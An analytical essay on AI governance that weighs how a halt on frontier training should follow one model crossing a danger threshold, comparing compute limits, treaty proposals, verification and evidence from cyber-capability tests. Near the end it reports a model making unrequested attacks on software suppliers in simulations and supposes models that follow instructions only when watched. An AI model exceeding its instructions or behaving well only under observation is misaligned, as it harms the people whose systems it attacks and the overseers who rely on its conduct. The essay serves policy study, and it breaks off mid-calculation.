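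The calculation also assumes steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would immediately let developers match A's capability while staying under a line set at half of A's compute. To allow for such a discovery in advance, regulators would have to set the line at about 6.9×10^25 FLOP and stop C as well.

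Partly for this reason, the MIRI agreement restricts research on better training methods as well as large runs. Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without them, halting all runs of comparable scale can delay AI by months, and perhaps by a year or two if the compute limit starts very low.

The line should eventually move up again if safety improves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes raising a compute limit in steps, each tied to a condition. It recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions. It also warns that companies with money at stake will work hard to meet a condition whether or not the risk behind it has gone. This warning applies to A and B, which would both want the line raised as soon as possible.

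### Harmless runs

A limit based on compute will stop some runs that pose no danger. Scher and colleagues partly address this with exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that their agency considers safe. Such runs could exceed the 10^24 cap under supervision. For example, a company training a very large model to predict protein shapes could apply for an exemption.

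An exemption of that kind does not help B, which is training a general-purpose model that might turn out to be harmless. The argument for stopping B anyway is that halting a harmless run is a smaller mistake than allowing a second dangerous model. The halt would set B back some months, but once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that all the copies are gone. This argument is good when the trigger is the ability to escape control or to automate AI research, but weaker when it is skill at cyberattacks, since B could restrict access to the finished model.

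Regulators could soften the rule by testing a halted developer's partly trained model and letting the developer resume training if the model is far from the danger threshold. They would then be relying on the tests again, and a model's score halfway through training may not predict its final score.

### Efficient runs

Compute may also be a poor measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The paper lists ways to make a model more capable with little or no training compute: distillation, giving a finished model more time to work on each answer, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training.

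A line that is set from an actual crossing and lowered every few months avoids the worst of Hooker's criticism, which targets numbers written permanently into law. Inspectors would still need a way to find a dangerous model below the line. The MIRI agreement begins monitoring at a hundredth of its cap, and the same ratio here would put every run above 2.5×10^24 FLOP under supervision. C could continue, but inspectors would test its model during training. If the model crossed the trigger with only 10^26 FLOP, C's run would become the new starting point and the line would drop to 5×10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar adjustment that doesn't depend on finding a dangerous model, in which the threshold would change whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any before it.

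None of this stops A from getting more out of the model it already has by running it for longer. Barnett points out that if producing dangerous results this way requires a great deal of compute, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. The inspectors would then have a chance of noticing, but they would need a separate power to intervene.

### Runs just below the line

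Any numerical limit encourages people to go right up to it. B could cancel its run of 4×10^26 FLOP and start one of 2.4×10^26 the next day. The margin is meant to make this tolerable, since B would be using less than half of A's compute and should not reach the trigger unless its methods were more than twice as good. B could not easily hide such a run either. Under rules like those in the MIRI agreement, inspectors would see B's code beforehand and allow only training techniques from an approved list, so B could not combine the maximum compute with an untested new method.

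B might try to avoid having its compute counted by splitting its training among many small sites. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. One such cluster would take about 500 years to reach 2.5×10^26 FLOP, and a thousand working together without any loss of speed would take six months. Splitting a run this way is impractical when the limit is this high, but it becomes more practical as the limit falls and distributed training improves. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce.

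The harder problem arises when A, B and C are all training at the same permitted size. None of them can gain an advantage by using more compute, so they will compete on efficiency. A and B will also have spare staff and chips to devote to it, and every improvement makes the line obsolete sooner. Their progress might be slower than usual because they could not test new methods at full scale, but nobody knows which effect would be larger. Regulators could lower the line faster, which would soon stop C too, or restrict research, which would mean supervising what scientists work on as well as what their computers do.

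## The case for halting everyone worldwide

A worldwide halt stops C on the same day as A and B, so regulators do not have to work out how much compute C could safely use. Supporters of a worldwide halt think C must stop because they most fear losing control of an AI system.

### Why it matters little whose model it is

A model that escapes its developer's control, unlike one whose main danger is misuse, is dangerous whatever the developer intended and wherever the company is based. MIRI argues that one reckless project outside an agreement could undo the restraint of every country in it. A partial halt also stops the careful developers first, leaving the least careful in the lead.

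Suppose developers A, B and C each had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a model over the next few years, and the risks were independent. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 per cent. Stopping A alone would lower it to 19 per cent, and stopping both A and B to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and they may overstate the benefit of partial halts, since C might take more risks if it saw a chance to overtake A.

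The argument is much weaker for a short halt. C is six months behind A, so at its old pace it would only just reach the trigger as a six-month halt ended, and stopping it would prevent little danger. But if the halt lasts until somebody can show that a more capable model is safe, C has time to pass the trigger and keep going, so leaving it out of the halt would defeat the halt's purpose.

A worldwide halt could also make countries and companies more willing to stop. PauseAI (2024) argues that they will not give up a competitive advantage for long unless their rivals stop too. The group campaigns for a moratorium whether or not a test finds danger.

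### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a treaty that comes close to a triggered worldwide halt. In its first outline, from late 2024, the signatories would include at least the United States and China. They would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes would set that threshold.

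Narrow systems, such as climate models, could continue. A general-purpose model could also continue if its developer showed that the risk of losing control of it was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year. The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit of 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent a year, which is more than 5,000 times as high. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's own institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The exemption would therefore probably let very few frontier models through.

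Scholefield and colleagues worked out the treaty in more detail in 2025. The institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to count the operations and revise the threshold as methods improved. Every developer above the threshold, including those working for governments or armed forces, would have to accept audits of its models, security and management. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that companies could not, but this one makes no such exception.

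The threshold only selects models for review. The institutes would consider the risks of misuse and other malfunctions as well as loss of control. Each government would enforce any pause in its own territory.

Read literally, the 2025 version would stop only A's model, while the 2024 outline would stop all three developers unless B and C could prove their training was safe. A treaty meant to stop everyone would need the broader clause from 2024 and the procedures from 2025.

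The proposal would also need a clearer burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to act only if the institutes determine that it does. A worrying but inconclusive test would meet neither standard, so governments would not have to act. The proposal also lacks a rule for settling disagreements between institutes.

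Disagreements are likely because an institute may be able to closely examine only models developed in its own country, where it has the access and security clearances it needs. Institutes in other countries would have to accept its results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. If the American institute found A's model dangerous, Beijing might have to stop C on evidence that its own experts had not seen.

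### A one-month pause led by the United States

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a more modest plan that it describes as work in progress. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of leading experts, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators, would decide when that threshold had been reached. The panel would not need to find that any particular model was dangerous.

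Other countries could keep training. Those that verifiably paused, and did not steal model weights or take other aggressive steps, could send delegates to a convention during the month. The delegates would help draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Forethought expects the US government would probably still make the final decisions.

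In the running example, A and B would stop, and C's government could either take a seat at the convention or spend the month narrowing the gap. If it chose the second, C would still be about five months behind A. A country with a long lead could therefore accept the plan, though Forethought concedes that even a one-month pause might be too long if the lead were only a few months.

The plan could also fail if AI advanced so fast that the explosion was well under way before the delegates met. Forethought suggests that governments could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as the panel made its finding. The convention could extend the pause, but a government that had promised one month would not have to agree to a second.

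### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tells a year-by-year story of how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

In the AI 2040 scenario, the US government is alarmed by a series of AI models, concludes that it has lost control of events, and proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing the race. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while they negotiate, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The project's supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes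 a ban on compute-intensive AI research that lasts about six months of 2029.

Training then resumes in data centres that both governments can inspect, under a ceiling on capabilities that the governments set and raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models roughly as able as the best human experts, and spend years using those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

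Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) takes seriously the option of extending the 2029 stop, called Plan S, but does not recommend it, for fear that the pause would collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race. It cites the START and New START nuclear treaties, which lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which survived barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time.

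### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's essay of 4 June 2026 sets out conditions for a pause without proposing one. It argues that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and institutions can keep up. A pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that this makes both American and Chinese participation essential.

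The laboratories would also have to be able to check on one another. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, a bad actor could use a slowdown to get ahead in secret (*Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace. The two positions are compatible, because companies could design the checks while governments ordered the halt.

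Critics doubted Anthropic's motives because it had filed to sell shares to the public three days earlier. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused it of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take", as Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down* reports. Anthropic released two new models five days after the essay, which is consistent with both its view that stopping alone achieves little and Marcus's suspicion.

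The proposals differ in how a halt would begin.

| Proposal | What starts the halt | Who stops | Triggered or scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes judge the risk too high | All potentially unsafe training in signatory countries (2024), or the dangerous model (2025) | Triggered |
| Forethought's one-month pause | An expert panel finds that AI has crossed a threshold | US developers and any countries that join | Triggered |
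| Plan A's first pause | The United States and China reach a deal, in 2029 in the story | All new training runs | Scheduled by agreement |
| Plan A's later pause | Models reach the level of top human experts | Developers in all participating countries | Triggered |
| Anthropic's option to pause | Not specified | Leading laboratories in several countries | Neither so far |

### Who counts as everyone

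None of these plans would stop everybody who trains AI. They all depend on the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, but differ in how they deal with the rest of the world.

Even signatories may withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends letting a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took around four months. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips and began building, the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period makes sense for a compute cap meant to last for years, but it would undermine a six-month halt, because a country that gave notice on the first day could resume training two months early.

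MIRI's proposal would make leaving harder. A departing country would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it later raced to build superintelligence.

Countries without frontier developers matter less at first. In Plan A they eventually join as observers with little say, and in return they get data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks their agreement is not strictly necessary because no other country could do much with AI. That could change if companies moved their chips and researchers to countries outside the agreement.

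A halt on frontier training does not have to cover every AI developer. Fudan University objects that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups that also develop AI. But at the speed assumed earlier, a laboratory with 100 H100s would need about 160 years to repeat A's run, so a compute threshold could safely exempt it for now. The threshold would have to fall as methods improved.

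A worldwide halt would stop open-weight projects, which publish their models for anyone to download, from training new frontier models, but it could not recall the ones they had already published. University of Toronto researchers used an open-source AI tool to build an experimental computer worm that changes its hacking strategy as it spreads. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, told the Inquirer that smaller models raise security concerns too. A halt on frontier training would do almost nothing about the danger from models like these.

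A could also publish its weights during the halt, giving everyone outside the agreement a model that had already crossed the danger threshold. Plan A advises against releasing frontier weights partly because secret projects could build on them. A worldwide halt should therefore forbid publishing dangerous weights as well as training new ones.

### Can a coalition hold without everyone?

MIRI accepts that some countries might refuse to join its proposed agreement, but argues that a coalition could still prevent them from building superintelligence. Coalition members would stop exporting AI chips and the machines that make them. They would gather their own chips into monitored clusters, which would also prevent outsiders from renting them remotely for a forbidden run. Members would bar their citizens from funding, teaching or carrying out banned research anywhere in the world.

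Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. If a country moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

There is a strong argument that a worldwide halt could restrict the supply of new chips, because so few companies can make them. According to MIRI, US companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines used to etch the most advanced chips, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off almost all supply to anyone outside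 it.

MIRI's coalition could not do so without China, which has its own chip designers and factories, even if they are behind. China also has C, which in the running example is only six months from the trigger. The coalition can therefore manage without many small countries, but it needs both of the two largest AI powers.

Chips that countries already own are a bigger weakness. About 16,000 H100s could repeat A's run in a year at the speed assumed earlier. If algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, the number would fall to about 5,300 after one year and 600 after three. MIRI expects these chips to wear out or become obsolete. It also thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That may be right for superintelligence, but a developer outside the coalition could reach a trigger set well below that level with much less effort.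 It would then have crossed the same trigger as A, and nobody in its own country would be there to order it to stop.

Members could cheat in the same way. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s, the 1.5 per cent that inspectors missed would equal 15,000 H100s, almost enough to repeat A's run in a year. The project calculates that a secret effort of this kind would still need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. If so, a halt of several years could survive some cheating, as long as members did not panic when they suspected it.

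Researchers can also move abroad, and MIRI concedes that even a few leading ones could make a large difference to a programme outside the coalition. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research and threatening to arrest those who join banned projects abroad. This might work on well-known experts, but it would be of little use once a more efficient method was public. Slowing the spread of methods would mean limiting what scientists publish, which Plan A is reluctant to do because outsiders need that information to judge the risks.

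The threat of force is the least convincing part of the argument. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden technology. Sabotage has repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. By MIRI's reasoning, if even one country built superintelligence despite a ban, it could kill everyone. A coalition might also hesitate to attack a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

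The coalition could probably hold for some years if it included both China and the United States and was already monitoring most of the world's chips before a model crossed the threshold. It would be much less secure if it started monitoring them only afterwards.

### One disputed test could stop the world

False alarms would do the most damage under a worldwide halt, and they may not be rare. If five laboratories each tested two harmless new models a year, and each model had a 2 per cent chance of failing by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 18 per cent.

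Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate would reduce the yearly chance to about 0.4 per cent, but inspectors would miss more of the dangerous models. If each test caught 90 per cent of them, only 81 per cent would fail both. Real tests would also share some flaws, so a second one would help less than these figures suggest.

A commenter on Forethought's plan made a similar objection, that a benchmark could indicate an intelligence explosion when none was happening. The plan partly answers this, since its experts could overrule the benchmarks. A mistaken one-month pause would also do far less harm than an open-ended halt. The best arrangement is probably a short halt after the first finding, while institutes in other countries repeat the test, and a longer halt only if they confirm the result.

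For that to work, C's government would have to trust what it saw. Plan A calls for nearly all frontier research to be public, including code and experiments but not model weights. Outsiders could then look for mistakes without relying on A's staff. Publishing that much would also help secret projects. Plan A estimates, very roughly, that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to them.

### Verification may not be ready

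Anthropic admits that AI agreements are harder to verify than nuclear arms agreements. Fudan University explains that inspectors can look for missile silos, while a company can train a model unseen in a private data centre. There is no agreed standard for checking that a laboratory has stopped, and no independent body to do it. Military work also makes verification harder. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, where foreign inspectors would be unwelcome.

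According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology that Plan A relies on would take one to two years to prepare. If A crossed the trigger next month, neither C's government nor A and B could reliably check that the other side had stopped. AI could also go through several generations while governments negotiated, according to Fudan University.

Supporters can answer the point about negotiation by having governments agree on the treaty before any model crosses the threshold, which is the main attraction of a conditional treaty. They can also reasonably answer the point about technology, because a complete stop is easier to verify than a slowdown. *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that governments could enforce a ban on compute-intensive research through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without seeing each other's code. The largest data centres use as much electricity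 as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide.

Companies would want to keep serving customers during the halt, so the chips would stay on and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using them for training. Until the monitoring technology is ready, the safest option is to switch off many of the chips. That would take AI services away from millions of people and make governments even less willing to sign an agreement to halt.

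### Governments may refuse

CBS News reported in late September 2026 that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration had not supported Anthropic's proposal in June either. An executive order issued two days before the essay favoured voluntary partnerships with AI companies over mandatory approval. Outlook Business reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for warning of catastrophe and then racing ahead.

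Opponents also argue that governments have too much to lose. The technology analyst Rob Enderle, whom Fudan University cites, considers a global pause practically impossible because of economic incentives and national security. This applies most to the United States, which leads and would be giving up the chance to win, while China might welcome a tie.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its essay, told the BBC that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake pedal. He wants society to develop ways to slow AI down when necessary, which does not require slowing it down today. A president who opposes a pause now could in principle sign a conditional treaty, because the treaty would stop nothing until the institutes found a danger. But the president might still refuse to let a foreign institute's finding halt American companies.

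Forethought argues that a pause would also benefit the leading country, because rivals would be less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack before it became too powerful. Political leaders might also fear that an intelligence explosion would undermine their own position. These are plausible reasons for Washington to accept a month's pause, but weaker reasons to accept a halt with no fixed end.

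Governments can change their minds quickly after a shock. The Trump administration's order against two Anthropic models in June came days after their release, though it required nothing of China. Alexander hopes that a crisis will make governments look for a plan, and that Plan A will be ready when they do. But if governments waited until a model crossed the threshold to start building the monitoring technology, it would not be ready for another one to two years, and C needs only six months to reach the trigger.

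## What one crossing shows about other models of similar scale

Any halt that extends beyond A's lineage stops B, although no test has found anything wrong with B's model. Part of the justification is that B's run is nearly as large as A's, so B's model can probably do what A's can. That inference is stronger when the trigger measures a capability than when it measures a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do, such as breaking into a network that nobody asked it to touch. Rival models of similar scale seem to gain broad capabilities at about the same time, but there is much less reason to think they share propensities.

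### Two developers, one simulated attack

In spring 2026, models from two rival developers passed the same test within weeks of each other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built the test, a simulation called The Last Ones in which a model tries to take over a corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The earlier models Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, had not finished it.

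Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI thought other models with these capabilities would probably follow. At the end of April, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

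AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those results and a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5. It also covers a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 runs | Not finished |
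| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Whether these models crossed together depends on where the trigger is set. All three would have crossed a trigger of one completion of The Last Ones in ten runs. Only the newer checkpoint of Mythos would have crossed a trigger of a one-half success rate, or of any completion of Cooling Tower. If a trigger is set at the limit of what the leading model can do, only that model will tend to cross it, at least at first.

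Ten runs are also too few to rank models this close together. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time, so testers could easily record a crossing for A and none for B even if the two are equally able. Test conditions also have to match. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. A rival tested with fewer tokens would look weaker than it was.

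The AISI results are good evidence that when A crosses a cyberattack trigger, B may be close to crossing it too. They are weaker evidence that similar scale is the reason, because AISI does not give the training compute of either model. The two companies may have succeeded at the same time because they had similar methods and data. The reason makes little difference to whether B should stop, but it matters a good deal if regulators plan to use compute to decide who else must stop.

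### One number for most abilities

A broader comparison also suggests that leading models resemble one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the equation

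score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

A single number per model accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on one with more than 40. This suggests that models do not have very different mixtures of skills. The number also correlated closely with METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. The ten best models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, compared with an increase of 1.05 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

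The exceptions matter for a halt, though. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. If a trigger tests a narrow skill, A might cross it because A has specialised in that skill, while B might not, despite a similar general score. Most of the benchmarks also test things like mathematics and reasoning, and the study does not test whether the result applies to hacking or self-copying.

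### Why compute can mislead

Compute is a less reliable guide than a general capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference of more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

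A change in training methods explains this. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for the training that came after it. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to teach models, during that later stage, to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new later training produce the same performance as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI applied the techniques to a smaller model, probably because using them on one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

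If testers had found GPT-5 dangerous and regulators had then stopped every run of at least the same size, they would have stopped a run like GPT-4.5's, which was at least as large but produced a much weaker model. If GPT-4.5 had been the dangerous one, a compute limit set just below the amount it used might have allowed GPT-5.

Comparisons of scale between companies can be just as misleading. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform them.

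These comparisons rest on outside estimates of compute, and the GPT-5 case may have been unusual. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once the company learned to apply the new methods at larger scale. If developers all adopt similar methods, compute becomes a better guide again until one of them finds another way to do more with less compute.

### How much methods differ

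Estimates of algorithmic efficiency help show how far two runs of the same size could differ. Each estimate in the table is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls in a year. The last column applies this factor to developers A and B, assuming B's methods are three months older than A's. B used 80 per cent of A's compute, and its older methods get less capability from the same amount of compute.

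| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers | B's run, in terms of A's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | About 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 61% of A's |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6× | Frontier models, leaving out those trained by distillation | 51% |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16× to 60× | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 40% to 29% |

At the lowest rate, B's run is nearly equivalent to A's, but at the highest it is equivalent to less than a third of A's. What counts as "comparable compute" therefore depends on an unsettled estimate.

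The figure of about 3 has the most support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of around 3 or 4 a year, including one from Amodei. But the 2024 study behind the first row covered only pre-training, so it didn't include the improvements that made GPT-5 possible.

Ho and colleagues based their higher figure on the assumption that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F, so that C = k log F + b, where b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. The result is very sensitive to k. Using one Llama family at a time gives central estimates from 4 to 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

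The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis that MIRI published. For each capability level, it compares the compute used by the first model to reach that level with the smaller amounts later models needed. The median rate of decline across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. A critic in the comments pointed out that the results varied enormously between levels, and that later models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks. But the critic also thought 3× a year was too low, and forecast that the compute needed for one high level of capability would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

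These rates measure how few resources followers need to repeat what the leader has already done, often with help from the leader's outputs. They overstate how much A's own methods improve in three months, so the last row of the table is probably too pessimistic about B's run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates that methods improve by a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author guesses about 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50. He also admits that one of his own papers made the "clearly false" assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

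Better data may account for much of this progress. If A crossed because it had bought thousands of realistic hacking exercises for its model to practise on, a rival's model of the same size trained without them might be far from the trigger. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make size useless as a guide to ability. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute.

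Size may also matter more than these figures suggest, because some improvements work better on large runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with the transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds at the frontier, C could copy A's methods and still gain less from them, because its run is only a fifth as large. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the compute used in any of the three runs in the example.

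### When identical runs turn out differently

Even if B copied A's recipe exactly, B's model might not acquire the same skills. A training run starts from random weights and goes through its data in a random order. A number called a seed sets both, so changing it gives a slightly different run.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one experiment, they took two small versions of the Qwen language model, reset part of each at random, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. The training data included some multiple-choice questions. Some runs of the smaller model learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. Every run of the larger model, which had three times as many weights, learned the format.

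The chance of learning the skill can therefore rise gradually as models grow, even if researchers who train one model at each size see a sudden jump. Near the middle of that rise, one of two identical runs can learn the skill while the other doesn't. The first developer to cross a trigger may well be in that middle range, because some developer would probably have crossed before models were large enough for every run to succeed. So chance matters most just after A crosses, when regulators have to decide about B.

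The timing varies too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five sizes of a small language model called Pythia, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned the task, while some of the smaller models never did. The runs that succeeded did so at very different points in training. The probability that a model gave the right answer stayed close to zero, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

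They traced the jump to the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When they copied the patterns from after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, that checkpoint could do most of the task. So even if tests halfway through B's run find no dangerous skill, the skill may appear by the next checkpoint.

Broad performance varies much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs and found that average accuracy at a given size barely depended on the random seed, apart from two unusual runs. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, so two models with the same average often got different questions right.

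All these models were tiny by frontier standards. The Pythia models had at most 410 million weights, while a frontier model may have hundreds of billions. Frontier developers also train deliberately for valuable skills and can correct a run that fails to learn one, so chance probably has less influence on whether B's model can write code. Chance may matter more for unusual skills that nobody was trying to teach. A trigger based on broad ability is therefore more informative about B's model than one based on a single unusual skill.

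### Propensity depends less on size

AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. If one company's models can differ this much in what they do unasked, models from different companies presumably can too. However, the comparison does not isolate the propensity to attack, because Astra is also more capable and may succeed at attacks that an earlier model would have abandoned.

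A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues separates the two more clearly. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, so that "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" Two rules fit all the training examples. A model could move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The rules give different answers only for more complicated sentences, such as "The dog that can swim is barking".

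Most of the 80 seeds produced a six-layer model that followed the correct rule every time, but some produced one that never did. Three-layer models were mostly inconsistent, scoring around 70 per cent, so the extra layers made the models more systematic, though not all in the same way.

By analogy, A's and B's models could behave equally well in training but learn different things from it. One might learn to stay within its instructions, and the other to do so only when somebody is likely to check. Nobody could tell which was which from their sizes. The analogy is loose, since small models learning grammar are very different from frontier models choosing what to attack, but it shows why models of equal scale may not behave the same way.

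Tests of propensity may also exaggerate differences between models. Measures of gender bias varied widely across the Pythia runs, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable tests explain most of the variation. Rival developers' models can share a bad habit if the developers train them in the same way. If A and B both reward a model for finishing a task and never penalise it for exceeding its instructions, both models may learn to exceed them. The reason to suspect B's model would then be the shared reward scheme, which a small developer could use too.

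### How far A's crossing should raise suspicion of B

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the scale of A's and B's runs is enough to reach the trigger with most training recipes. If it is enough, each model crosses with probability 0.8. If it is not, a model crosses only with an unusually good recipe or by luck, with probability 0.1. Before any tests, the chance that B has crossed is

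0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

Then A crosses. That would have been much more likely if the scale was enough, so the probability that it is enough rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.45, or about 0.89. The chance that B has crossed becomes

0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose testers examine B with a test that catches 80 per cent of crossings and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing. B could still have crossed and slipped through. The probability is

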